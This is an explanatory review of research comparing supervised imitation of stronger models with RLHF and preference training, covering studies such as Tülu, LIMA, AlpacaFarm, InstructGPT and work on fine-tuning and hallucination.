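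The imitation model's answer had the same layout: an introductory paragraph, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary. It claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, although REINFORCE has no critic. It also said that actor-critic methods have the advantage of learning "the policy and actor simultaneously", but the actor is the policy. All four differences in its list are wrong. Someone who knows the subject would see the errors within seconds, but a crowdworker paid about 15 dollars an hour would have to look up both algorithms first.

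*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found a similar weakness in other raters. Annotators marked ten types of error in models' answers, and the researchers estimated how much each type affected the overall score that people gave. Refusing to answer had the strongest effect, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the score much less. The annotators also had trouble judging each criterion separately. When they saw an answer to a different question, they marked it down for factuality as well as relevance, even though the mismatch didn't make the answer less true.

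Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert raters and harder prompts for evaluation. Both also matter for RLHF, because a reward model learns from the same kind of judgement. Preference training will do little to discourage confident mistakes if raters barely penalize them.

### A wider test: *How Far Can Camels Go?*

About two weeks after the Berkeley preprint, a team led by Yizhong Wang, who had also led the work on Self-Instruct, published a larger comparison, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023). The team tuned models on twelve public datasets, some written by people and some generated by OpenAI's models. They also tuned models on a mixture of seven of them, which combined human-written examples with imitation data, and called the resulting models Tülu.

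Their results for LLaMA-13B partly contradict the Berkeley study. Besides MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the tests below include BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and TyDiQA, a set of questions in eleven languages about given passages. The last row gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003.

| Test | LLaMA-13B | Tuned on ShareGPT | Tuned on the mixture | ChatGPT |
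|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 27.0 | 40.5 | 76.0 |
| BBH | 39.3 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 66.1 |
| TyDiQA | 43.2 | 30.5 | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| HumanEval | 28.6 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4's preference | | 70.5 | 56.5 | 83.6 |

Training on ShareGPT alone closed 27% of the gap to ChatGPT on MMLU and 20% on GSM8K, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had found no improvement from similar data. The prompts may explain part of the MMLU difference. Wang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, which puts an untuned model at a disadvantage, while the Berkeley team gave five. However, Zheng and colleagues had also measured a five-point gain for Vicuna, and both teams supplied worked examples on GSM8K, so the prompts can't explain all the differences. The teams also used different ShareGPT collections, and Wang and colleagues' version included answers from several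 models. Neither team identified the cause. The safest reading is that broad imitation can raise some capability scores moderately, and that the Berkeley finding of no gain does not hold for every dataset and test.

Both studies found that imitation can also make a model worse. Training on ShareGPT lowered LLaMA-13B's TyDiQA score by 12.7 points, more than the original gap between it and ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model lost some of its ability in other languages because the training data contained so little of them. Training on the mixture avoided the drop, which partly answers the Berkeley team's open question of whether adding other data could prevent such declines.

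In their reply to the Berkeley study, Wang and colleagues argue that imitation data can bring significant improvements if it covers enough skills and domains. Their mixture did have a better average than ShareGPT, but its largest gain over untuned LLaMA-13B, on GSM8K, did not depend on a teacher model. A dataset of worked reasoning written by people alone raised LLaMA-13B's score from 14.5 to 40.0, almost as high as the mixture did, so the kind of example mattered more there than who or what wrote it.

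Their evidence on base models agrees with Berkeley's and is stronger, because they held size nearly constant. They tuned four models with about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture and averaged each model's six scores. OPT, pretrained on 180 billion tokens, averaged 22.2; Pythia, on 300 billion, averaged 26.2; LLaMA, on one trillion, averaged 38.3; and LLaMA-2, on two trillion, averaged 45.7. Since the tuning data was the same, the 23.5-point gap between OPT and LLaMA-2 must come from the base models.

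Tuning also mattered less as the base model grew. The mixture raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's MMLU score by 13.3 points but the 65-billion-parameter version's by only 0.5, and it lowered the larger model's BBH score by 3.7 points. The best open model on each test averaged 87% of ChatGPT's performance, but this is weak evidence of tuning's effect because untuned LLaMA-65B already had 86% of ChatGPT's score on MMLU.

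GPT-4 was a misleading judge of these differences. The model tuned on ShareGPT won far more often than the one tuned on the mixture, although the latter did as well or better on all five benchmarks. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, GPT-4's preferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer. Wang and colleagues doubt that this number alone explains the preferences, because GPT-4 performs well on other tasks. They also asked 18 researchers and students to judge some answers. When these experts judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own, they favoured a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on human-written data over the 7-billion-parameter Tülu, while GPT-4 preferred the smaller model.

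### Is the limit in the teacher or in the training?

Imitation models might fall short because ChatGPT's answers are a poor source of knowledge, or because supervised training on any example answers adds little knowledge. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate these explanations because it used both human-written and synthetic datasets. It compared full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter of a model, with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, helpfulness and three other qualities.

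To see what tuning had changed, the team checked how highly the untuned model ranked each token in the tuned models' answers, given the preceding text. With LoRA, the untuned model usually ranked the same token first, and the differences were concentrated at the beginnings of sentences, in words such as "However". Full fine-tuning changed word choice throughout.

More data did little for the LoRA models. When Ghosh and colleagues increased a mixed dataset from 1,000 examples to 326,000, the factuality score of LLaMA-2 13B rose from 3.76 to 4.05, which they do not count as a significant improvement. Under full fine-tuning, the same increase raised the score from 2.57 to 3.33, still below what LoRA achieved with 1,000 examples.

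The comparison may exaggerate the harm of full fine-tuning. After the team tuned Mistral 7B, another open base model, on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, it scored 4.29 for factuality with LoRA and 1.2 with full fine-tuning. A score so close to the minimum suggests that the training damaged the model. The team used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for both methods, and a rate that suits LoRA can be too high for full fine-tuning.

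Ghosh and colleagues also studied where made-up statements come from. Experts marked false or useless phrases in models' answers and then looked for their origin in the training data. They traced 87% of the phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about related concepts, compared with 13.9% for models tuned with LoRA. In one case, a model's answer to a question about the largest and shortest English words drew on examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The figures depend on the experts' judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that such links are hard to detect, whether by hand or automatically. The models were trained on LIMA and a dataset from the company Databricks, both written by people, so the problem is not limited to imitation.

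Long example answers also led a model to invent facts. LIMA contains detailed answers from online forums, and a LLaMA-2 model tuned on them wrote at similar length even when it knew little about the subject. It would begin with correct facts and then invent more to fill the space. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers and retrained the model on them. Its new answers had less depth but were more factual and more helpful. Training a weak student on ChatGPT's long answers carries the same risk, because the student lacks the knowledge that ChatGPT uses to fill them.

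### The step from these results to human feedback

Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions during training, and Wang and colleagues say the same of their own tests. This could make the gap to ChatGPT look too large. If ChatGPT would have scored 28 on Natural Questions without this contamination, rather than 31, local imitation would have closed 7 of the 8 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT instead of 7 of 11. But ChatGPT's contamination can't explain why broad imitation lowered LLaMA's score from 20 to 15, because that comparison doesn't use ChatGPT's score.

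The way the data was collected is a more serious limitation. ShareGPT-Mix contains whatever people happened to post, and the team did not look for the student's weaknesses and ask ChatGPT for examples that targeted them. The success of local imitation, and of Wang and colleagues' mixture, suggests that better prompts would have helped. They are unlikely to have closed the whole gap, given how much the base models differed.

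These results don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because ChatGPT also had a stronger base model than its imitators. Pretraining probably accounts for most of the difference on tests such as MMLU, since the base model had a large effect in both studies. It is still unclear how much human feedback contributes to qualities that MMLU does not test.

Gudibande and colleagues are more favourable to imitation than their title suggests, concluding that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's persona and behaviour without expensive annotation. Imitation would then be a substitute for collecting human feedback, but they did not test this, since all their students started from weaker base models than the teacher's. Their measurements of style and their finding that the students became less toxic support part of the claim. But lists, length and tone are the easiest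 parts of behaviour to copy, and the study did not measure whether students admit what they don't know or follow complicated instructions.

Gudibande and colleagues also used ChatGPT only as a source of answers. They mention that it might have provided feedback too, as in RLAIF, but they didn't test this. Ghosh and colleagues likewise exclude RLHF and DPO from their experiments, but they did score the 7-billion-parameter chat model that Meta had made from LLaMA-2 with RLHF. Overall, it beat the versions they had tuned from the same base model. It led their LoRA model trained on 326,000 examples by 0.10 points on requests for information, 0.40 on writing and 0.50 on explaining procedures. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the lead either to RLHF or to a larger and better set of example answers, but it's impossible to tell which from their data.

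## Why copying answers transfers manner more than knowledge

The Berkeley students picked up ChatGPT's lists, length and tone without its accuracy. The training objective explains part of this. An imitator minimizes the SFT loss on the teacher's text. Averaged over everything the teacher might write in reply to a prompt $x$, that loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

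where $q$ gives the teacher's probabilities and $p$ the student's. $H(q)$, the entropy, measures how much the teacher's own answers vary, and the student can't change it. The student can only reduce the second term, its divergence from the teacher. If it reached zero it would have copied everything, knowledge included, so the objective itself does not rule out learning facts.

The training loss gives every token equal weight. A date adds no more to the loss than an equally unexpected "However", although only a wrong date makes the answer false. Suppose four tokens in a 200-token answer state a fact the student lacks, and the student gives each of them a probability of 1%. Those four add 4.6 each to the loss, or about 18 in total. If the other 196 tokens add 0.5 each on average, they contribute 98. Learning the teacher's phrasing might lower that average to 0.3 and reduce the loss by 39, about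 twice the reduction the student could get from learning the fact perfectly. The phrasing also recurs in thousands of other answers, whereas the fact may appear only once, so the student learns common patterns of form first and rare facts last.

Base models learned their facts from the same kind of loss, so the loss can't fully explain why copying answers transfers manner more than knowledge. Pretraining also uses far more text, in which many facts appear repeatedly.

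### What pretraining has already supplied

A model may also have little left to learn from tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, their word for the tuning that follows, only teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

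"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, and wrote most of the rest themselves, keeping the style of the answers uniform and the prompts varied. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases, Bard's in 58% and GPT-4's in 43%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

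The Alpaca comparison is the cleanest because both models had the same base. It supports the claim that training on a few careful examples can work better than training on many careless ones. The result against text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence about RLHF, which OpenAI had used on that model, because the base models differed and the 65% includes ties. The raters also judged open-ended answers, where form matters a lot. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a model needs few examples to learn a format, but much weaker evidence that it has nothing else to learn.

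If 1,000 examples are enough, copying ChatGPT also saves little, because a small team can write that many answers itself.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison that Ghosh and colleagues later used, in which a base model ranks the tokens of a tuned model's answer. Across 1,000 prompts, the base Llama-2 ranked the token chosen by Meta's chat version first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the other tokens were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which organize an answer, make it polite or begin a refusal. The base model would also have chosen most of the names and numbers that answered the question.

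The share of displaced tokens was similarly low for a version of Vicuna, which had only imitation training, and for Meta's chat model, which had RLHF. In the team's evaluation, an untuned base model also matched or beat some tuned models when its prompt included three worked examples in a suitable style and some general instructions.

The change is larger than it looks from these percentages. In a 200-token answer, about 45 tokens differ from the base model's most likely token, and about 16 of those fall outside its top three. A few of these tokens can decide the whole answer, because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's text up to that point. If the tuned model begins a calculation with the right step, every later step is easier to predict. The result also depends on the tuning method, since Ghosh and colleagues saw much larger shifts with full fine-tuning than with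 LoRA.

### Training on facts the student doesn't know

Imitation can also make a model less truthful. In an April 2023 talk, John Schulman, who had led the reinforcement learning team behind ChatGPT, argued that supervised training teaches a model to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets out the argument in writing. Suppose a developer trains a model on a factual question with its correct answer. If the model had already learned that fact, the training teaches it to use the facts it has when someone asks. If it hadn't, it may memorize that one answer, which does little harm or good, or it may learn a more general habit of producing plausible answers whether or not it has the facts. The developer can't easily avoid this, because nobody has a list of the facts a model has learned.

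Gao had made a similar point in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) about human demonstrators, who may know more than the model that copies them. Goldberg applied it to models trained on GPT outputs. LLaMA and ChatGPT know different facts, so LLaMA learns to guess wherever ChatGPT knew more. It may also learn to refuse questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT could not. A student that copies its teacher's "I don't know" therefore hasn't learned to recognize the limits of its own knowledge.

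Goldberg's remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and loses points for false ones. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. Answering then scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. The SFT loss has no such threshold. Goldberg admitted that good scoring is hard to design, and that if a model never says "I don't know", training has no such answers to reward.

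One reader objected in the post's comments that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper showed the supervised model making things up less often than the RLHF models. Another replied that this was true only of the largest version.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism directly. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. To estimate what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time, giving 170 answers per question. If none was correct, they counted the fact as unknown. They divided the known facts into those for which the most likely answer was always correct, those for which it was sometimes correct, and those for which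 only random samples were correct.

They then tuned the model on equal-sized sets, each drawn from one of these groups, and tested it on new questions. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly, first when they stopped training at the best point (usually after five to ten passes through the data) and then after 50 passes. The last column covers only questions about facts the base model had always got right.

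| Facts in the training set | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and at the best stopping point it had learned only a small fraction of them. At that point it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had once answered reliably. Most of the damage came later, and after 50 passes over the unknown facts, it failed on almost half of those questions.

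In other runs, the team mixed known and unknown facts and fitted a line to the results after each pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning all the known examples adds 3.65 points and learning all the unknown ones subtracts 4.15. Learning unknown facts about where places are could also make the model worse at other kinds of question, such as who founded a company. A habit of guessing would explain this, unlike a store of wrong facts about places.

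This supports Schulman's diagnosis better than his remedy, because the methods that reduced the harm all used supervised training. Stopping early removed most of it, and so did leaving out the unknown examples. The team also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were unknown. At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, but wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. Developers can evidently estimate what a model knows well enough to help, though the estimate took 170 trial answers per question.

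How much this matters for an imitation model is less certain. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers, and few imitators train for 50 passes. But a long ChatGPT answer may contain many facts that the student lacks, and checking a whole paragraph against the student's knowledge is harder than checking a single name. A 2024 experiment they cite is closer to imitation. It trained one model on text from a pretrained model and another on text from a version that could look facts up. The second model was less factual, even though its teacher had better information.

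The damage may spread because newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, according to a finding cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). This is consistent with the borrowed phrases that Ghosh and colleagues traced to the training data.

### Mistakes that build on one another

During training, the student predicts each token of a text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If it names the wrong inventor in the first sentence, for example, it must write the second sentence after a mistake that the teacher would rarely have made, and it has had little training in recovering from such mistakes.

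Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get for any system that learns by copying an expert's actions. Suppose the student errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and in the worst case gets every later step wrong too. An error at step $t$ of $H$ then spoils $H - t + 1$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

$$\epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{H} (H - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

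which grows with the square of the length. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, a student that recovers at once makes 0.1 errors on average in a 100-token answer and 0.2 in a 200-token one. The limits for a student that never recovers are about 5 and 20. Doubling the length has roughly quadrupled the damage.

Real answers rarely go this badly, because one wrong word doesn't have to spoil everything after it. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) also doubt that compounding errors are the main problem for language models. They start from a theoretical result by Foster and others. If the student can represent the teacher exactly, training on fixed examples with the usual loss can be as efficient, in the worst case, as training that lets the student practise and consult the teacher.

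Zhang and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used it to teach a student that started from the same model. Plain SFT on the teacher's answers brought the student up to the teacher's level, and having the teacher score the student's own attempts added nothing. A second test, on school mathematics, used a far stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and a tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama as the student. After SFT, this student remained well short of its teacher's level and also forgot more of what it could do before. The answers in both tests were worked solutions of similar length, so the greater mismatch between teacher and student looks like a better explanation than length.

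The two teachers also wrote differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the student's capacity. Still, with the same starting model, cheap imitation recovered everything that reinforcement learning had added on these tasks. The rewards came from checking answers, though, not from human preferences. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives possible noise in the expert's feedback as another reason why a student may need to practise on its own answers.

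### Is post-training only surface?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of one task at a time and scored them on benchmarks instead of asking raters. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. A formula like this can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the models were still improving well beyond 1,000 examples.

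The team also trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

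An analysis of the wrong answers showed that the models had largely stopped making formatting mistakes after about 100 examples, while their reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training set. This confirms the hypothesis for format but contradicts it for task performance, though the models may have been learning to apply skills they already had.

To test for new knowledge, the team collected 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended and tuned the model on a question and answer about each. The tuned model answered 65% of those questions correctly, which mostly shows that it had memorized them. Questions that needed one further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news, are a better test. Accuracy on these rose from 12% to 37%, and from 27% to 55% for a model that had first practised multi-step questions. So tuning can add facts, and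 practice in reasoning helps a model use them. Both models still made things up about the events.

Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong in his textbook, but he accepts much of its premise. He describes post-training as elicitation, drawing out and strengthening useful behaviour already in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1 teams, which start the season with a chassis and an engine and then find large gains by improving the rest of the car. He disagrees that a thousand examples are enough. In his view, LIMA did well on tests that reward chat style, and those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta wouldn't train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone. He also points to base models that, through reinforcement learning on mathematics, learned to write out long chains of reasoning and then did better on a range of reasoning tests.

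The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much training it takes to bring out an ability, and less about where the ability comes from. Gekhman and colleagues support a middle position. They agree that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, but they found that the choice of tuning examples changed how well their model used it. With the same format, training on facts the model only sometimes got right worked better than training on facts it always got right (43.6% against 40.5%).

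### When copying should work

Copying should work best when the student has a strong base model, preferably one close to the teacher's. The student will then have already learned most of the facts in the teacher's answers, so training on those answers teaches it to use these facts and gives it less practice at guessing. The same-base experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the most favourable case for copying.

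A weaker model can still do well on a narrow task by imitating a stronger one, as the Berkeley team found with local imitation, because it doesn't need the rest of the stronger model's knowledge. The examples have to show the skill itself, as worked solutions do, since training Llama on a thousand good general answers barely improved its mathematics.

Acquiring broad knowledge through imitation would take an amount of data closer to that used in pretraining. At GPT4All's price of about $500 per million answers, and with 200 tokens per answer, matching LLaMA-13B's trillion training tokens would cost about $2.5 million. That is more than ten times the estimated $210,000 of computing for LLaMA-13B's pretraining, and the imitator would still have to pay to train on the text.

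## What preference training adds when the base model is the same

Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI compared versions of GPT-3 trained with and without human feedback. In 2023, much of the team behind Alpaca ran a similar test on LLaMA, in which the model without feedback had been trained to imitate a stronger model.

### Models with and without feedback

Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 at three sizes and had labelers compare the models' answers with those of the largest SFT model, which had 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT, the version with RLHF, won about 73% of the time. Labelers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly, so InstructGPT had learned more than the preferences of the labelers who trained it. However, it also required more human work, because contractors ranked answers in addition to writing demonstrations. The result can't show whether spending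 the same money on more demonstrations would have worked as well.

In that study's best-known result, labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. This is better evidence of what post-training as a whole adds than of what feedback adds, because the small model had also been through SFT. Untuned GPT-3 is also a weak baseline. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to it 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

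*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a case closer to imitation. The team tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples, whose answers come from text-davinci-003. The tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 other instructions, and 16 crowdworkers picked the better answer in each pair, at a total cost of 3,000 dollars. The team fitted a reward model to these choices and used it in several ways. One was PPO, the reinforcement learning method used in ordinary RLHF. Another was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model selects one, without further training of the model. A third, expert iteration, runs SFT on the selected answers. Finally, crowdworkers compared each model with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

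| Model | Wins against text-davinci-003, according to people |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 of the teacher's answers | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 of the teacher's answers | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then SFT on the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| SFT on 10,000, then expert iteration | 45.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, with best-of-1,024 sampling | 50.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then PPO | 55.1% |

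Imitation alone accounted for 38 of the 49 points between untuned LLaMA and the best model. Using five times as many examples gave a slightly lower score. Training on human preferences added the other 11 points, and the resulting model scored higher with these raters than the teacher it had imitated.

Meta used far more feedback to train its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company stopped collecting written examples at 27,540 and then gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons. The team had inspected 180 examples and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own. More written examples would therefore have taught the model little, but annotators could still pick the better of two answers, even when they might not have been able to write a better one themselves.

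Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators compared answers from recent models, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on answers unlike those it learned from. In the early rounds Meta ran SFT on the answers that the reward model scored highest, and later it added PPO. The third version got worse at writing rhymes, which Meta corrected by bringing back the best answers from earlier rounds. The rounds don't isolate the effect of feedback as well as the other two studies do, because the prompts, the comparisons and the reward model all changed at the same time.

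Meta also used imitation within its own pipeline. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidate answers for the reward model to select from, and the smaller models learned from the selected answers. Meta paid for the human judgements once and passed part of their benefit on to the smaller models.

### Behaviour or capability

Most of the measured gains are in behaviour. Compared with GPT-3, InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks that should be answered only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The comparison is with the untuned model, so some of these improvements come from SFT.

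RLHF by itself lowered GPT-3's scores on several capability tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. They recovered much of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its tuning data was over 96% English and contained little code. GPT-3 could already do these things with a carefully written prompt. Training changed the model's behaviour by making an existing ability easier to use, even if a user experiences it as a new skill.

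Truthfulness is harder to classify, because a model can avoid a false statement either by knowing the answer or by admitting that it doesn't. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the RLHF models tended to decline to answer rather than confidently state a falsehood. GPT-3 was worse at this. A model can improve in this way without learning any new facts.

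A win rate can also make a change in behaviour look like a gain in capability. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, people preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO model to text-davinci-003 in 55.1% of comparisons, and ChatGPT to text-davinci-003 in 52.9%. The researchers did not believe that their model was better than ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and the raters preferred longer answers. On AlpacaEval, without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

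Lambert describes preference training as mostly about style and subtle human preferences, with a smaller gain in capability. In Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, he adds that no amount of RLHF will make a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4, though some papers claim otherwise. Preference training is therefore a poor way to close the capability gap between a small imitation model and its teacher.

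### What a pair of answers teaches

Suppose a user asks why summer is warmer than winter. One answer explains that Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere receives more direct sunlight for half of the year. Another answer, just as fluent, wrongly says that Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Earth is closest in early January, during the northern winter.

SFT on the first answer raises the probability of all its tokens, including those that any fluent explanation of the seasons would contain. It provides no information about the second answer, which the model may still produce when someone words the question differently. A labeler who sees both and chooses the first gives the model an example to avoid as well as one to copy. Since both answers are equally well written, fluency can't explain the choice, and the reward model has to learn some other difference, which may be the right one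 or something incidental such as length.

The RLHF objective determines how far a preference moves the model. If training solved that objective exactly, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers $A$ and $B$ would become

$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,A) - r(x,B))/\beta}$$

Suppose the SFT model gives the false answer twice as often as the true one, and 60% of labelers would choose the true one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two scores then differ by 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the last factor is about 58, so the true answer becomes about 29 times as likely as the false one. Real training only approximates this solution, but the example shows how a modest majority among labelers can reverse which answer the model gives more often.

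The results of Dubois and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers matter. When the team ran SFT on only the preferred answers, the win rate fell from 44% to 38%. In tests with simulated labelers, marking answers as good or bad during SFT also did not help. DPO, which contrasts the two answers directly, did as well as PPO in those tests, so the benefit does not seem to require a separate reward model.

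The pairs also consist of the student's own answers, so a labeler corrects mistakes the student makes. The labeler judges the whole answer, so one false step can make it lose the comparison even if every other sentence is fine.

Feedback can also make a model better than the people or models that supplied its examples. If a model gives an excellent answer to some prompt one time in ten, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will be excellent. A reward model can select that answer if it scores it above the others, and training can then make such answers common. In the best-of-1,024 result, for example, selection alone raised the student from 44% to 51% against its teacher, with the same parameters as after imitation. The student could already write answers at that level, but not reliably.

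### New prompts and varied answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether the gains hold on unfamiliar inputs. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarize Reddit posts, once with SFT alone and once with RLHF based on about 64,000 human comparisons, then had the models summarize news articles too. For general instructions, they used the models released by Dubois and colleagues and added a test in which each request had several steps. GPT-4 judged the answers.

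RLHF beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and its advantage tended to grow as the test inputs differed more from the training data. Other measures, such as how much each model's score dropped on new inputs, were less clear. The instruction results are not independent evidence, since they come from the same models that had already done well in the earlier study. But they are directly relevant to imitation, because the SFT model had learned from text-davinci-003.

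In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training sample. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features. It doesn't compare RLHF with SFT, so it can't explain why one generalizes better than the other.

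The better results came with less variety. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, then measured how much the answers differed in wording and meaning and how much they contradicted one another. A model's answers to the same prompt were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT. On some measures, its answers to different prompts were also more alike.

The formula for the exact solution shows why this can happen. If the SFT model wrote two good opening lines for a story equally often, and people preferred one of them by 60% to 40%, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the preferred line would take 98% of the probability. This would matter little to a user who wants one dependable summary, but a lot to a novelist asking for ten ideas.

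RLHF may not cause all of the sameness in chatbots' answers. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity in different ways. Developers can also recover some of the lost diversity. The method in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) increased diversity over ordinary RLHF by 17% in a 2-billion-parameter model and by 6% in a 7-billion-parameter one.

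### Why a reward model helps at all

Even if comparisons are useful, it is odd that reinforcement learning gets more out of them than direct training does. People judge only the original pairs. Reinforcement learning generates new answers, but the reward model that scores them gets all its information about human preferences from those pairs, so the scores add no new human judgement. Going through a reward model can only lose information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under ideal conditions, RLHF and a direct method such as DPO produce the same model. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

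In practice, offline and online training don't arrive at the same model. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The offline and online versions both started from the same SFT model and used DPO, so that they would differ only in their data. The offline version learned from human preference pairs. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the same human pairs ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used only a fraction of the human data.

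The team then tested several explanations for the online advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, though it should have helped if the additional samples were simply making optimization easier. The advantage also remained when all the training pairs came from one model, which gave the reward model a narrower range of answers.

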